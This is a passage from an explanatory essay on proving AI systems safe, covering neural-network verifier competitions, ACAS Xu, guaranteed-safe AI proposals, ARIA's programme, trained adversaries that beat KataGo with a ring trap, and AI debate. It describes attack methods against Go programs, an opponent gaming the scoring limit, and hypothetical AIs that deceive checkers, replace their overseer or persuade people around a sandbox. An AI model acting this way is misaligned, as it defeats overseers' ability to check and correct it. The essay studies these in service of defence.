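### Solvers in 2026

An annual competition measures how much solvers have improved. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report on 13 tools, which the organisers ran on rented computers of equal cost. The ACAS Xu set has 186 tasks, each pairing one of the ten properties with one network. Three tools solved every task within the limit of 116 seconds per task, proving the property in 139 and finding a counterexample in 47. The tasks include the five checks that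 Reluplex didn't finish.

Much of the improvement comes from better bounds. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, uses straight lines that depend on the inputs instead of fixed numbers, and computes them quickly on graphics processors. In the toy network, a is at most x and b is at most 1 − x, so adding the two lines gives y ≤ 1 without splitting. Splitting is still necessary for real networks. One deliberately simple entry, which tries to find a counterexample and then computes bounds of this kind without splitting, solved only half of the ACAS Xu tasks.

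Across the 24 benchmarks in the main track, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of 3,373 tasks, or 94%. The competition has grown since the previous edition, which had eight teams and 16 main benchmarks, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

The next table compares four of the 2026 benchmarks. Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a network.

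| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Average time limit | Solved by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | about 90 seconds | 12 of 12 |
| Generators of driving images | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 17 minutes | 20 of 21 |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |

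The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to check. The image generators can be far larger than the classifiers, but they have only five inputs, so a solver can divide up the input range. When a network has thousands of inputs, the solver usually has to split ReLUs instead. The percentages also depend on which tasks each benchmark's designers chose. The α,β-CROWN team designed the CIFAR-100 set and removed images that a basic method could already verify. Another set deliberately includes tasks that α,β-CROWN had failed to finish in 1,000 seconds, and the best result on that set was 38 out of 60.

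Most of the image tasks concern robustness, meaning that no small change to an image's pixels alters its label. This property is useful but narrow, because it covers only images close to one picture. The largest network in the competition, an image classifier, has 138 million parameters, and some of its tasks allow changes to only one pixel.

The benchmarks include only small transformers. The two image transformers have about 70,000 parameters each, and their designers removed layers to make them easier to verify. One benchmark uses sentences, including questions about whether the user is talking to a robot. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the solver then checks a small classifier with about 4,000 parameters. The proof covers a box of numbers around a sentence and its rewordings, but not the language model.

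### From one decision to a whole flight

In property 3, the two aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they cover 1,800 feet in less than a second. An aircraft turning hard immediately would move only about 20 feet sideways in that time. The proof shows that the network doesn't report "clear of conflict" at this point, but by then it may be too late for any advice to help. Whether the aircraft collide depends mostly on earlier advice.

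Each piece of advice changes the flight path, and so the distance and angles that the network receives next. It also helps determine which of the 45 networks gives the next advice. A proof about the whole flight has to cover this loop, including the motion of both aircraft. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) points out that nobody had proved that, with the ACAS Xu networks, the aircraft could never collide, whatever their starting positions.

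One way to find such a proof is to compute the set of all positions the aircraft could reach after one step, then after two, and so on, and check that no set includes a collision. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) used this approach to verify that two systems were safe. However, the systems were simplified examples inspired by early versions of the real ones, some of which were not public. Marzari and colleagues explain that a solver has to overestimate each set to keep the calculation manageable. These overestimates grow with the number of steps, so a set may eventually include a collision that could never happen.

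In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) approximated the system by dividing its possible states into a grid, then traced backward from collisions to the states that could lead to them. This failed to prove the system safe, possibly because the grid was too coarse, so they refined the grid until they found encounters that also ended in a collision in the original system, without the grid.

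This is the most important result about the ACAS Xu prototype, and it doesn't contradict the proofs by Katz and colleagues, which cover only single decisions. Conversely, a network may give odd advice in one situation without ever causing an accident.

An invariant can sometimes reduce checking a whole run to checking one step, as in the Pong proof. The control systems in the competition are checked this way. Their designers combine the policy, a model of the physics and a learned function that marks some states as safe into a single network. The solver then checks that the marked states satisfy the safety constraint and that they lead only to marked states. Three tools settled all 12 tasks, with six proofs and six counterexamples.

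These systems have at most six state variables, and the proofs depend on the model of the physics. In a related benchmark about a small drone, the model of the physics is itself a neural network trained to approximate the drone's motion, so a proof applies to the real drone only as far as the approximation is accurate. Most tools leave out the physics. All but one of the formal methods in Marzari and colleagues' comparison check single decisions.

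### Hard networks and rounding errors

Katz and colleagues proved that checking even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is quick to check, but every known method for finding one, or proving that none exists, can take exponentially long in the worst case. Their proof turns any 3-SAT problem, a logic puzzle about choosing true or false for a list of variables, into a network that can produce a certain output only if the puzzle has a solution. A solver that was fast on every network could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, which most computer scientists think is impossible.

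How hard a network is to verify also depends on how it represents its behaviour. One set of competition tasks comes from ReluSplitter, a program that rewrites a network so that it behaves exactly as before but is harder to verify. A solver may therefore prove one network safe but run out of time on another that behaves identically.

Rounding is another problem, because proofs usually treat numbers as exact, but computers often store them approximately. In the toy network, y is exactly 1 when x = 1. If a computer stored the weight 2 in a as 2.0000001, y would be 1.0000001, violating y ≤ 1 even though the proof is correct for the exact network. Engineers can allow for this by proving a slightly stricter limit than they need.

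The solver may also round its calculations. Reluplex did so because exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower. It measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and corrected it when it exceeded one millionth. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this procedure does not guarantee a correct result.

Rounding can make it unclear which answer is right. In earlier years, the competition accepted counterexamples that only approximately met the conditions, so one tool could prove a property while another submitted a counterexample to it, and both could count as correct. In 2026, a counterexample's input had to meet the conditions exactly, and the organisers ran the network on it themselves. If the output fell short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still received its points, but its counterexample could not overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues note that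 how borderline cases are classified may still depend on the software that runs the network.

### Trusting the solver

Solvers have bugs, like other programs. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner had one such answer, and the fourth-place tool had 94. A tool loses 150 points for a wrong answer and earns 10 for a correct one.

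The organisers usually don't know the correct answers in advance. If a tool wrongly claims to have proved a property, they normally find out only when another tool produces a counterexample. Some benchmarks include problems with known answers. One contains counterexamples that its designers hid from standard search methods, and another consists of 100 logic puzzles. These are useful tests of the tools, but they can't show that a particular proof about an aircraft is correct.

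The second-place tool, Vibecheck, makes this problem more pressing. Its developers had an AI coding assistant, Claude Code, write it over two months. It solved 3,108 tasks in the main track and isn't among the eight tools with faulty answers. The 1,161 counterexamples it found can be confirmed by running the networks, without trusting the AI's code, but a mistake in that code could make any of its 1,947 proofs wrong. The competition doesn't yet require tools to submit proofs that another program can check, though Ladner and colleagues call this a longer-term goal.

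Some tools also report that a property holds without proving it. In *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) distinguish verification from falsification, which looks for counterexamples but gives no guarantee if it finds none. One competitor, SobolBox, samples inputs and searches around the most extreme outputs. If it finds no violation, it may report that the property holds, an answer its developer describes as high-confidence but not sound. It did this 115 times on ACAS Xu without a penalty, but received penalties for two wrong answers on the image generators.

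### Properties nobody wrote down

Even a correct proof covers only the property someone wrote. Property 3 covers about one part in 40 million of the input range that Katz and colleagues give for the networks. That region is especially dangerous, so it matters more than its size suggests, but its edges are arbitrary. None of the ten properties forbids "clear of conflict" in the same head-on approach at 1,900 feet.

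People can add more properties, but only ones they think of. Comparing the networks with the lookup table would cover many situations that the ten properties don't, but any mistakes in the table would carry over to the check. The most important property, that the two aircraft never collide, isn't among the ten because it can't be stated as a property of a single decision.

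## Proposals to prove general AI systems safe

A proof that aircraft using the ACAS Xu networks never collide must include a model of the world outside the networks. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) proposes this approach for AI systems in general. Under the proposal, a system is "guaranteed safe" if it has a quantitative safety guarantee based on a world model, a safety specification and a verifier.

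### World model, specification and verifier

Suppose an AI system decides when a million electric cars in Britain charge. The world model describes the system's environment, including when drivers plug in and how the grid responds to a sudden change in demand. Dalrymple and colleagues want the model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, to overestimate the range of possible outcomes. It can leave out everything else. For example, it would need to include football matches only if they affect the grid, such as when millions of people boil kettles at half-time.

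The safety specification might require the grid's frequency to stay between 49.5 and 50.5 hertz. The verifier has to show that the AI system meets this requirement in the world the model describes. The result may be a proof, an upper bound on the probability of a violation, or something weaker, such as a guarantee that holds only as data or computation grows without limit.

The framework grades each component by how much safety it would provide. For world models, the lowest level is having no explicit model. Higher levels use a trained simulator that nobody can inspect, then causal models audited by human experts, then models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics. Specifications range from none to a complete account of everything people might want in every situation, and verifiers range from informal testing to formal proof.

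A strong verifier can't make up for a weak world model or specification, as a rough calculation shows:

P(harm) ≤ ε + m + s + v

Here ε is the verifier's bound on the probability of a violation, m is the chance that the real grid does something the world model doesn't allow for, s is the chance of a harm that the specification doesn't forbid, and v is the chance that the verifier is wrong. If ε is one in a million, m is one in a hundred, s is one in a thousand and v is negligible, the total is about 1.1%. The total would still be about 1.1% if ε were a thousand times smaller.

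The proof provides only ε, and people have to estimate the rest. The framework also allows a set of world models, or a probability distribution over them. This lets the verifier account for some of the uncertainty in m, but only for possibilities that at least one of the models includes.

### Checking a proof without trusting the prover

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that provable safety is the only path that guarantees safe, controlled artificial general intelligence. In their view, an AI's computations are dangerous only when they lead to harmful actions, so people can require even an inscrutable system to supply a safety proof for each action it recommends. AI searches for the proof, which is the hard part, and a small trusted program checks it.

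The proof has to be in a form that a program can check step by step, which Reluplex's proofs were not. Proof assistants such as Lean provide this. Lean's users write definitions, theorems and proofs as code, and a small program called the kernel checks the proofs. The code below gives a simplified policy for the delivery robot, with the distance to a drop in whole centimetres, and a theorem about it:

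```lean
inductive Action where
  | stop
  | forward

def policy (drop : Nat) : Action :=
  if drop < 40 then Action.stop else Action.forward

theorem stops_at_drop (drop : Nat) (h : drop < 40) :
    policy drop = Action.stop :=
  if_pos h
```

According to the theorem, the policy chooses "stop" whenever the drop is less than 40 centimetres away. The last line is the proof. In it, `if_pos` is the rule in Lean's library that an if-expression takes its first value when its condition holds, and `h` is the assumption that the drop is less than 40 centimetres away. The kernel looks up the policy's definition, checks that its condition is the same as `h`, and accepts the proof.

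Suppose someone changes 40 to 50 in the theorem but not in the policy. The theorem is then false, because the robot drives forward when the drop is 45 centimetres away. The kernel rejects the proof because the rule needs evidence that the distance is below 40, and `h` now shows only that it is below 50. A correct kernel would also reject any other proof of the theorem, however many an AI tried.

The kernel checks a proof the same way whether it comes from a mathematician or from an AI that is trying to deceive people. *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), says that people can gain speed from AI without having to trust it.

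Failing to find a proof is also less dangerous than failing to find a counterexample, because an action doesn't go ahead without a proof. A weak prover may therefore block useful actions, but it doesn't allow unsafe ones.

People still have to check everything above the last line. The definition could describe the wrong robot, and the theorem doesn't cover a broken sensor or a robot that is moving too fast to stop. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for ARIA's programme of the same name, Ammann expects that trust will depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the search for proofs. The experiments with temporal logic suggest that people are not very good at checking these.

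The kernel may have bugs too. One remedy is to check the same proof with several independently written kernels. In a presentation, the developers of Lean (2026) note that disagreements between kernels expose bugs that a single kernel would miss.

### What AI systems could prove by late 2026

Proofs about software used to take a great deal of labor. According to ARIA, verifying the 9,300 lines of code in seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years, or roughly one person-year per 340 lines. Most of this work is finding the proof, and AI systems have become much better at finding proofs.

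In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by writing proofs in Lean, as Ammann recounts in SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*. A 2025 benchmark of 12,504 specifications tested whether general-purpose language models could write programs that provably met them. Models succeeded on 82% of tasks in the language Dafny, 44% in Verus (a tool for the language Rust) and 27% in Lean. Dafny passes much of the proof to an automatic solver, which probably explains part of the difference.

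AI systems completed much larger projects in 2026. Early in the year, the team that develops Lean used general-purpose AI to write a Lean version of zlib, a compression library found in almost every computer. They proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data.

Later, Anthropic used Claude to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof is 129 pages long, and mathematicians expected the translation to take several years. SiliconANGLE reports that it took 11 days and that several dozen agents proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. An earlier attempt had failed, and the successful one used a tool that helps agents choose their next step. The task was difficult, but it was a translation of a known proof, so it is weaker evidence that AI can find new proofs.

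Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (22 October 2026) describes the largest software project. Working with the company Theorem, Anthropic used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. The proofs cover the compiled code that computers run, which matters because a compiler can introduce bugs into a correct program.

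The proofs described in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) average about 1.5 million lines per library. Nobody could read proofs that long, so they are useful only because a program can check them. They establish particular security properties, but don't prove that the libraries do everything their users want.

In November, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code also produced proofs about compiled code, according to TWiT.tv's *What Is Formal Code Verification* (2026), an AI-generated summary of a podcast.

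A verified program can still fail because of the software it runs on. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes a test that fed unusual inputs to a verified version of zlib. The test found a buffer overflow, an error in which a program writes past the end of a block of memory. The error was in Lean's runtime, the software that runs Lean programs, and the proof about zlib didn't cover the runtime.

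Software is also harder to specify than a mathematical theorem. Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line to state, and mathematicians agree on what it means. Metz points out in *Cyber Defence* that for software, someone must first specify how the program should behave, and designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong when people use it.

None of these projects proved anything about the behaviour of a large neural network. The proofs are about mathematics and ordinary code.

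### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Dalrymple launched the £59 million Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA to put these ideas into practice, and work began in 2024. The programme originally had three parts: tools for writing models and specifications and checking proofs, an £18 million project to develop AI that could use those tools, and applications in areas where mistakes are dangerous. It also aimed to build support for a "gatekeeper", a system of checks that a powerful AI would have to pass before anyone could use it.

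*Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (University of Oxford, 2025) reports that nine teams received funding to work on applications. One of them, SAGEflex, works on AI that coordinates electric cars, heat pumps and home batteries on the British grid. Similar methods had done well elsewhere, but grid operators had not adopted them because the methods lacked safety guarantees.

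In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the £18 million project. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that leading AI models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. He therefore saw much less value in paying a team to develop them, and ARIA put the £18 million towards the tools instead.

ARIA also dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications, for a less encouraging reason given on the programme's website, *Safeguarded AI*. The programme had hoped to demonstrate a safer way of offering AI to users than a general-purpose chat service. This depended partly on developers not making high-risk AI openly available, but ARIA concluded that they would.

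Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, also thinks timely international agreement on a gatekeeper is less likely than before. The programme now focuses on making society more resilient, starting with computer security.

According to Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’*, Dalrymple told the Guardian that the science needed to rely on advanced AI systems probably won't arrive in time, given the economic pressure. He thinks the next best option is to control the systems and limit the damage.

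By December 2026, ARIA was still building and testing its tools. One of the earlier application teams had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the chains. ARIA had also chosen eight cybersecurity projects, worth £22 million, whose aims include containing AI agents and protecting the code on Android devices.

The plan for these projects combines proof with a search for counterexamples. In each eight-week cycle, a team spends six weeks building and verifying a component, then an independent group of attackers spends a week trying to break it. The last week is for reviewing the results and choosing the next target. ARIA includes the attackers because the specification and the list of expected attacks may be incomplete, and the assumptions may fail in real use.

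### Modelling the world and defining harm

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts that anyone could prove in advance that a general AI would keep to its original goals. One of his reasons is that a proof based on current physics might lose its relevance when physicists revise their theories.

Human behaviour is probably a bigger obstacle to these proofs than physics. Engineers can describe a power grid without a final theory of physics, but nobody can reliably predict how a million people will respond to an AI's advice. A proof of safety is impossible if the world model allows every possible response, because some responses will end badly whatever the AI does. If the model excludes some responses, the guarantee holds only as long as people don't respond in those ways.

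One reply is to use AI only in narrow domains that engineers understand well. Ammann also describes a design with a main controller, a backup controller, and a monitor that can compare the world model with what is happening. If the two no longer match, the backup can take over. This design suits a power grid or a factory, where a simple safe mode may exist, but it is a poor fit for a general assistant, because people may already have acted on bad advice by the time the monitor detects a problem.

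Another reply is to prove an upper bound on the probability of harm, which doesn't require certainty about what people will do. This works for variation that the model describes, such as drivers plugging in at different times. If the model is wrong, the bound may not hold in the real world.

Harm is hard to define even with a perfect world model. Saxe (2026), in *Even superintelligent AI can’t just fix all the security bugs*, argues that specifications never state exactly what people want from a program. One response is to forbid only a few things that engineers can define, such as a frequency outside the permitted range. Proving that a system never does these things is useful, but it doesn't show that the system is safe in every way that matters.

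Ammann suggests specifications that limit how much the AI can raise the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing. This avoids blaming the AI for accidents that would have happened anyway, but someone still has to define a harmful outcome. Nobody has a definition of manipulation or recklessness precise enough for such a proof, and people disagree about how much risk is acceptable. The objection therefore still applies to general AI, though not to many engineering tasks.

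### Proving the output instead of the network

The third objection is that leading language models are far larger than the networks that solvers can check.

A neural certificate can reduce the work. It is a learned function whose existence implies the property to be proved, like the one that marks safe states in the competition's control systems. For a controller that should bring a machine to rest, the certificate might act like a measure of energy that falls at every step. Ammann notes that checking such a certificate takes much less work than finding one. Neural certificates could extend proofs to larger controllers, but they require a model of the machine and a precise property, and both are missing for most of what a language model does.

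For software, a better reply to the objection about size is to check what the network produces instead of trying to prove the network itself safe. Claude's proofs about the 123 libraries don't depend on anyone understanding Claude. For code with a clear specification, the network's size and intentions don't matter, as long as people have chosen the right specification and the checker works.

However, the guarantee then applies only to the code, not to the AI that wrote it. A model whose programs have all been verified may still give dangerous advice in conversation. Tegmark and Omohundro would require a proof for every action, but proving that an action such as sending an email is safe again raises the problems of modelling the world and defining harm.

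It may also be possible to prove properties of the environment in which an AI runs. A verified barrier could stop an agent from reaching files or networks outside its permitted area, whatever the agent tries. The proof would cover the barrier's code, but the barrier wouldn't stop the agent from persuading someone to carry out a harmful action for it.

Many attacks on computer systems already avoid the code in this way. ARIA estimates that 60–70% of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks comes from attacks that rely on phishing, other manipulation of people, or tampering with suppliers. Even if every program had a correct proof, those proofs wouldn't cover these attacks.

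## A trained opponent that found a flaw in Go programs

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues applied an idea much like Christiano's auxiliary AI. They trained an AI to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. The Go program KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its network has about 47 million parameters and Go has roughly 10¹⁷² possible positions, so nobody can read the policy or try every case. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019 to practise and to analyse games, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, none had exploited the flaws described here.

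### Training against a fixed copy

KataGo chooses each move by combining its network's suggestions with a search through possible continuations. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before it moves. Without search, KataGo plays about as well as a top-100 European player. Wang and colleagues estimate that with more than 128 visits it is stronger than any human.

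They trained a much smaller network to beat a copy of KataGo that no longer learned. The training worked as follows:

1. The opponent starts with random numbers in its network and plays against an early, weak version of KataGo.
2. Before each move, the opponent searches ahead. It uses its own network to choose its own moves and queries KataGo's network to predict the replies.
3. After a batch of games, training adjusts the opponent's network to predict who will win and to favour the moves that its search preferred. It learns only from its own moves, because the aim is to beat KataGo, not to imitate it.
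4. Once the opponent wins often enough (at first half of its games, later three quarters), it faces a stronger version of KataGo or one that searches more.

The opponent could query KataGo's network about any position but could not see its weights. It was trained to win, and its objective did not explicitly include the margin of victory.

Training the first opponent took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early. A game ends when both players pass, and KataGo passed while a few of the opponent's stones were still scattered across its territory. Human players would normally agree that such stones are lost and remove them before counting. The computer rules used in these games count them, so KataGo got no points for that territory. Wang and colleagues reject the explanation that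 KataGo was just following human custom, because its developers had trained it on these rules and the researchers had switched off its features for human-style play.

They then patched KataGo so that it could pass only when passing could no longer change the result. The first opponent lost all 1,000 games against the patched program, but another training run found a flaw in the patch. In some positions every move loses stones and the program should pass, but the patch forced it to move.

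Another training run, this time against the patched program, produced the opponent that made the study well known. Training it took the equivalent of 2,223 days on one V100 graphics processor, about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. The table shows its results against KataGo without the patch.

| KataGo's search per move | Games | Opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
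| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

More search helps KataGo, but it isn't a practical solution. Ten million visits can take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. Wang and colleagues tested KataGo with a billion visits on five positions from lost games in which it still had one last chance to win, and it chose a losing move in all five.

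### A ring of stones

The opponent first places a small group of stones that looks easy to trap. KataGo surrounds it with a ring of its own stones, and the opponent then surrounds the ring from the outside. KataGo could still save the ring, usually by capturing the small group in the middle, but it plays elsewhere until it is too late. The opponent captures the whole ring and wins the game.

For most of the game, KataGo's network typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99%. This estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture. Apart from the capture, the opponent plays poorly. In a game analysed on the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo's estimate was over 90% by the ninth move, and a strong human in its place would also have had a large advantage.

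Anyone can check that KataGo lost by replaying the game and counting the points. The loss alone doesn't prove that KataGo has a flaw, because its opponent could be a better player. But the trained opponent is not a better player. Wang, a novice at Go, beat it twice, by 36.5 and 65.5 points. In public play online, it ranked at about novice level after more than 2,300 games.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) turns this comparison into a standard called human robustness. In the test, an observer who knows exactly where a program is about to go wrong asks a person of ordinary skill to take over for those moves. The program fails if the person would consistently and deliberately do much better, without the benefit of hindsight. KataGo clearly fails, since an amateur can avoid the ring trap almost every time. The standard is useful because nobody can expect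 perfect play in Go, which makes "never lose" an unreasonable safety property.

People could also use the flaw. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the strategy from the opponent's game records. He then won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program on a public Go server, a version of KataGo that someone else ran. He had no computer help during the games, according to Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot*. Pelrine even won after giving the program nine free stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat virtually any player.

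Without further training, the trained opponent also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat either program, and the trained opponent was still predicting KataGo's replies instead of theirs. People have done better with the same strategy. Pelrine beat Leela Zero running with 100,000 visits, and other players have used the ring trap against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

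Finding the flaw seems to have required a machine. Years of expert use had not revealed it, and the researchers' simple handwritten attacks did not work well. The best, random moves near the edge of the board, won 45% of games when KataGo played black without search, but none worked well once KataGo searched with four visits. Once the machine had found the flaw, people could confirm, explain and exploit it without understanding either network.

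### Three attempts at a repair

Tseng and colleagues tested three defences by training new opponents against each repaired program.

The first defence, which KataGo's developers had already adopted in December 2022, was to start a small share of KataGo's practice games from positions in which the ring trap was under way. This worked against the original opponent, but new ones kept winning. One of them exploited a different flaw by setting up positions in which KataGo gave away two stones, apparently to take one back, although a rule against repeating earlier positions forbade the recapture.

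In the second defence, the researchers alternated for nine rounds between repairing the program and training an opponent to beat the repaired version. In each repair, the program played 18% of its practice games against the latest opponent and the rest against itself. The final program lost a few percent of its games against the opponents it had trained on, but it was slightly weaker in normal play, losing 66% of its games against the original KataGo.

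The third defence used a different type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbouring areas of the board. KataGo's main developer had suggested that such a network might learn to judge whether a group is safe by a local method that fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a program with a transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly. This program played at about the level of the best humans and won two of three games against professionals.

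The table gives the results of the main new opponents. The last column compares all the computing that went into an opponent, including any earlier opponent it started from, with the computing that went into the program.

| Repaired program | Program's visits | New opponent's win rate | Opponent's share of computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023, ring trap | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023, two-stone flaw | 512 | 91% | 6% |
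| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds, ninth opponent | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| After nine rounds, ninth opponent | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds, separate opponent | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The figure for the transformer looks odd because that program had relatively little training, while its opponent started from an opponent that Wang and colleagues had already trained. Training the opponent further took 409 GPU-days, compared with 563 for training the program.

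All these opponents except the one that used the two-stone flaw won with some form of the ring trap. The rings differed in size, position and what was inside them. A person who can defend against one version can almost certainly defend against the others, but the programs did not generalise in this way. The transformer result makes the convolutional network an unlikely cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only itself may never have to learn what happens to a large ring.

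The ring trap may look more common than it is because most of the new opponents began as copies of earlier ones that already used it. However, the separate opponent in the table began from an early version that did not use it, and still found a ring trap.

### When the opponent stops winning

The repairs made KataGo safer against known opponents. In February 2024, its developers added positions from the two opponents that had beaten the December version. By May, the ring-trap opponent's win rate had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the opponent that used the two-stone flaw lost all 200 of its test games. By the 3/n rule, those 200 games put its win rate below 1.5%. But this limit applies only to that opponent, and the next one won 75% of its games. Training it from an earlier opponent took another 293 GPU-days, less than 1% of the computing used to train KataGo by then.

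A failed search for a new opponent can be just as misleading. In rounds five, six and eight of the second defence, the new opponent did poorly once the program used 16 visits or more. In round five, the researchers gave up after 862 GPU-days, more than three times what the opponent in round one had needed. A tester might then have concluded that the program was safe. Yet the ninth opponent could beat every earlier version of the program, including those from these three rounds. Tseng and colleagues think that the weaker opponents had probably got stuck refining the first strategy that worked a little.

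The ninth opponent won 59% of games against the final program when the program searched with 4,096 visits. Two opponents trained separately against the same program won only 4% and 5% at that setting, so their results alone would also have been reassuring.

It is also hard to know when to stop searching for flaws. The original opponent made little progress against KataGo for a few hundred GPU-days, then suddenly found a strategy that worked even when KataGo used a lot of search. Tseng and colleagues could not tell whether one of their stalled opponents would have made a similar jump with more training. Kaur's calculation of how much evidence a failed search provides requires knowing how often the search finds a flaw that exists. Here that rate seems to depend on the opponent's starting point, the order in which it faces stronger programs, and luck.

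Tseng and colleagues define another kind of robustness as the least computing needed to train an opponent that beats the program at a given rate. Each successful opponent sets an upper limit on this amount, but a failed attempt doesn't set a lower limit, because a different training method might succeed with less computing.

Repair may still work. New opponents tended to win less often when the repaired programs searched more, and Wang and colleagues think much more training of this kind might make exploiting KataGo take too much compute to be practical. Over the nine rounds, training the repaired programs took 282 GPU-days and training the opponents took 5,114. A way to train varied opponents with less compute would therefore allow many more rounds.

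### What Go leaves out

Tseng and colleagues argue that if Go programs can't be made robust, other systems will probably be harder to protect. Go should be relatively easy to defend because the programs are far better than humans, an attacker can only place a stone or pass, and learning to resist attacks doesn't inherently conflict with playing well. This is reasonable, but KataGo's designers had not built it to resist such attacks, and self-play may have caused a weakness that systems trained in other ways don't share. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

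Whether a flaw matters also depends on who might exploit it. KataGo played for years without anyone noticing the ring trap, because ordinary opponents don't set it up. A delivery robot might similarly work well until someone tries to send it down the stairs.

Go is also unusually convenient for the attacker. The opponent could play against an exact copy of KataGo as often as it liked, and a program could score every game. Training took about a million games. A person who spent one minute judging each outcome would need about eight years of 40-hour weeks. Someone training an opponent to make an AI system give reckless advice would face roughly this problem, since no program can reliably count reckless answers.

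Even in Go, the opponents exploited the definition of winning. The first one won through a scoring rule that human players would not usually apply. While training the opponent that found the two-stone flaw, Tseng and colleagues noticed that it was prolonging many games until they reached the move limit. A game stopped there might count as a win for the opponent even if it would have lost by playing on. The researchers began to count these games as losses, which reduced the share of games reaching the limit from 59% to 22%. A larger penalty then eliminated them.

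They could fix this because they knew what a real win looked like. If an automatic judge decides what counts as harm, an opponent may learn to produce cases that the judge misclassifies as harmful, and people would have to recognise the mistake before they could correct it.

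## Debate: how two AIs argue before a human judge

A program can score a game of Go, but a person has to judge an AI's plan for moving a company's files to new servers, and may not see what is wrong with it. Christiano suggested giving that person a second AI. In Arbital's *Steps towards safe AI from online learning*, one AI devises a plan and another helps a human overseer check that the plan won't compromise the overseer's ability to evaluate it. This check matters most when the results take years to appear, because a plan could then score well by replacing the overseer with someone more agreeable.

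Christiano applies the same idea to code that is too complex for people to check. An AI earns a reward for finding problems in the code, perhaps after inspecting the whole reasoning process of the AI that wrote it. Another AI can help evaluate the checker, and so on. This works only if the chain ends with an AI simple enough for a person to evaluate. An AI could also argue for its own plan, but Christiano thinks it is much more effective to have a comparably intelligent AI look for holes in the argument.

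He also worked out a scoring scheme for a robot whose actions can be challenged in this way. One AI, Alice, proposes an action, and another, Bob, may challenge it. If Bob doesn't challenge it, Alice gets 1 point, Bob gets 0, and the robot acts. If he does, the two argue before a person, and the winner gets 1 point and the loser −1. Bob therefore gains on average from a challenge only if he is more likely than not to win. The person hears only the disputed cases, but an action that Bob wrongly lets through goes ahead without a human check.

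### The rules of the game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, turned these ideas into a game for training AI systems:

1. Two debaters see the same question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
3. A human judge reads the debate and decides who won, for example by asking which debater said the most useful true thing.
4. The winner's gain is the loser's loss, so a debater gains nothing by letting a false statement pass.

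In one example, two AIs, Alice and Bob, debate where a traveller should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has no answer that it expects to change the judge's mind. A debater who switches to Hawaii halfway through loses, because by switching it admits that its first answer was wrong.

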